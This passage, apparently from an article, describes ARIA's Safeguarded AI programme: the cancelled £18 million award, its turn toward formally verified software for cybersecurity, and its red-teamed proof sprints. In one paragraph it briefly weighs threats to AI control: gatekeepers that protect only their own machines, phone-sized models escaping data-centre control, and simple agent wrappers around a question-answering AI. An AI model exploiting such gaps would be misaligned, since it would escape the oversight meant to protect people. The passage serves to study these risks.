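In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million award, nearly a third of the budget. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected when he designed the programme. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to produce, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. He suggested a formally verified firewall as the first demonstration. Such a firewall could protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly use the internet for connections that once had their own wires.

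Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become technical adviser. Ammann gives a second reason for the change of plan. The programme originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, but by May 2026 she thought timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme turned to making society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. She cites HACMS and seL4 as evidence that verified software can withstand attack, and expects AI to make the work of verifying larger systems manageable.

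The loss of that consensus matters because a gatekeeper protects only the machines it is installed on. Omohundro's long-term design requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that happens the most dangerous. He also worries that models small enough for a phone may become capable of harm, which would make control through large data centres much less effective. Hatfield-Dodds adds that anyone can turn an AI that only answers questions into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly ask it what a robot should do next and pass the answers to the robot.

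Ammann still has wider aims for the programme, including verifying systems that control energy, transport and medical devices. She also wants specifications to be able to limit how much an AI's actions raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and she wants to help people inspect specifications and assumptions. She acknowledges that the programme's success may still depend on the reliability and alignment of the AI systems that write the proofs, even though nobody has to trust them blindly.

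ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme currently funds applications that are mainly about securing computers. It invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints, while a separate red team attacks each system. Keystone received its funding through a 2026 call of this kind. The approach resembles HACMS, but with AI writing many more of the proofs. It could quickly produce useful evidence about verified software, but not about whether a world model can keep an advanced AI system from doing harm. In May 2026, Ammann still described convincing demonstrations as a goal for the programme, which is due to end in late 2027.
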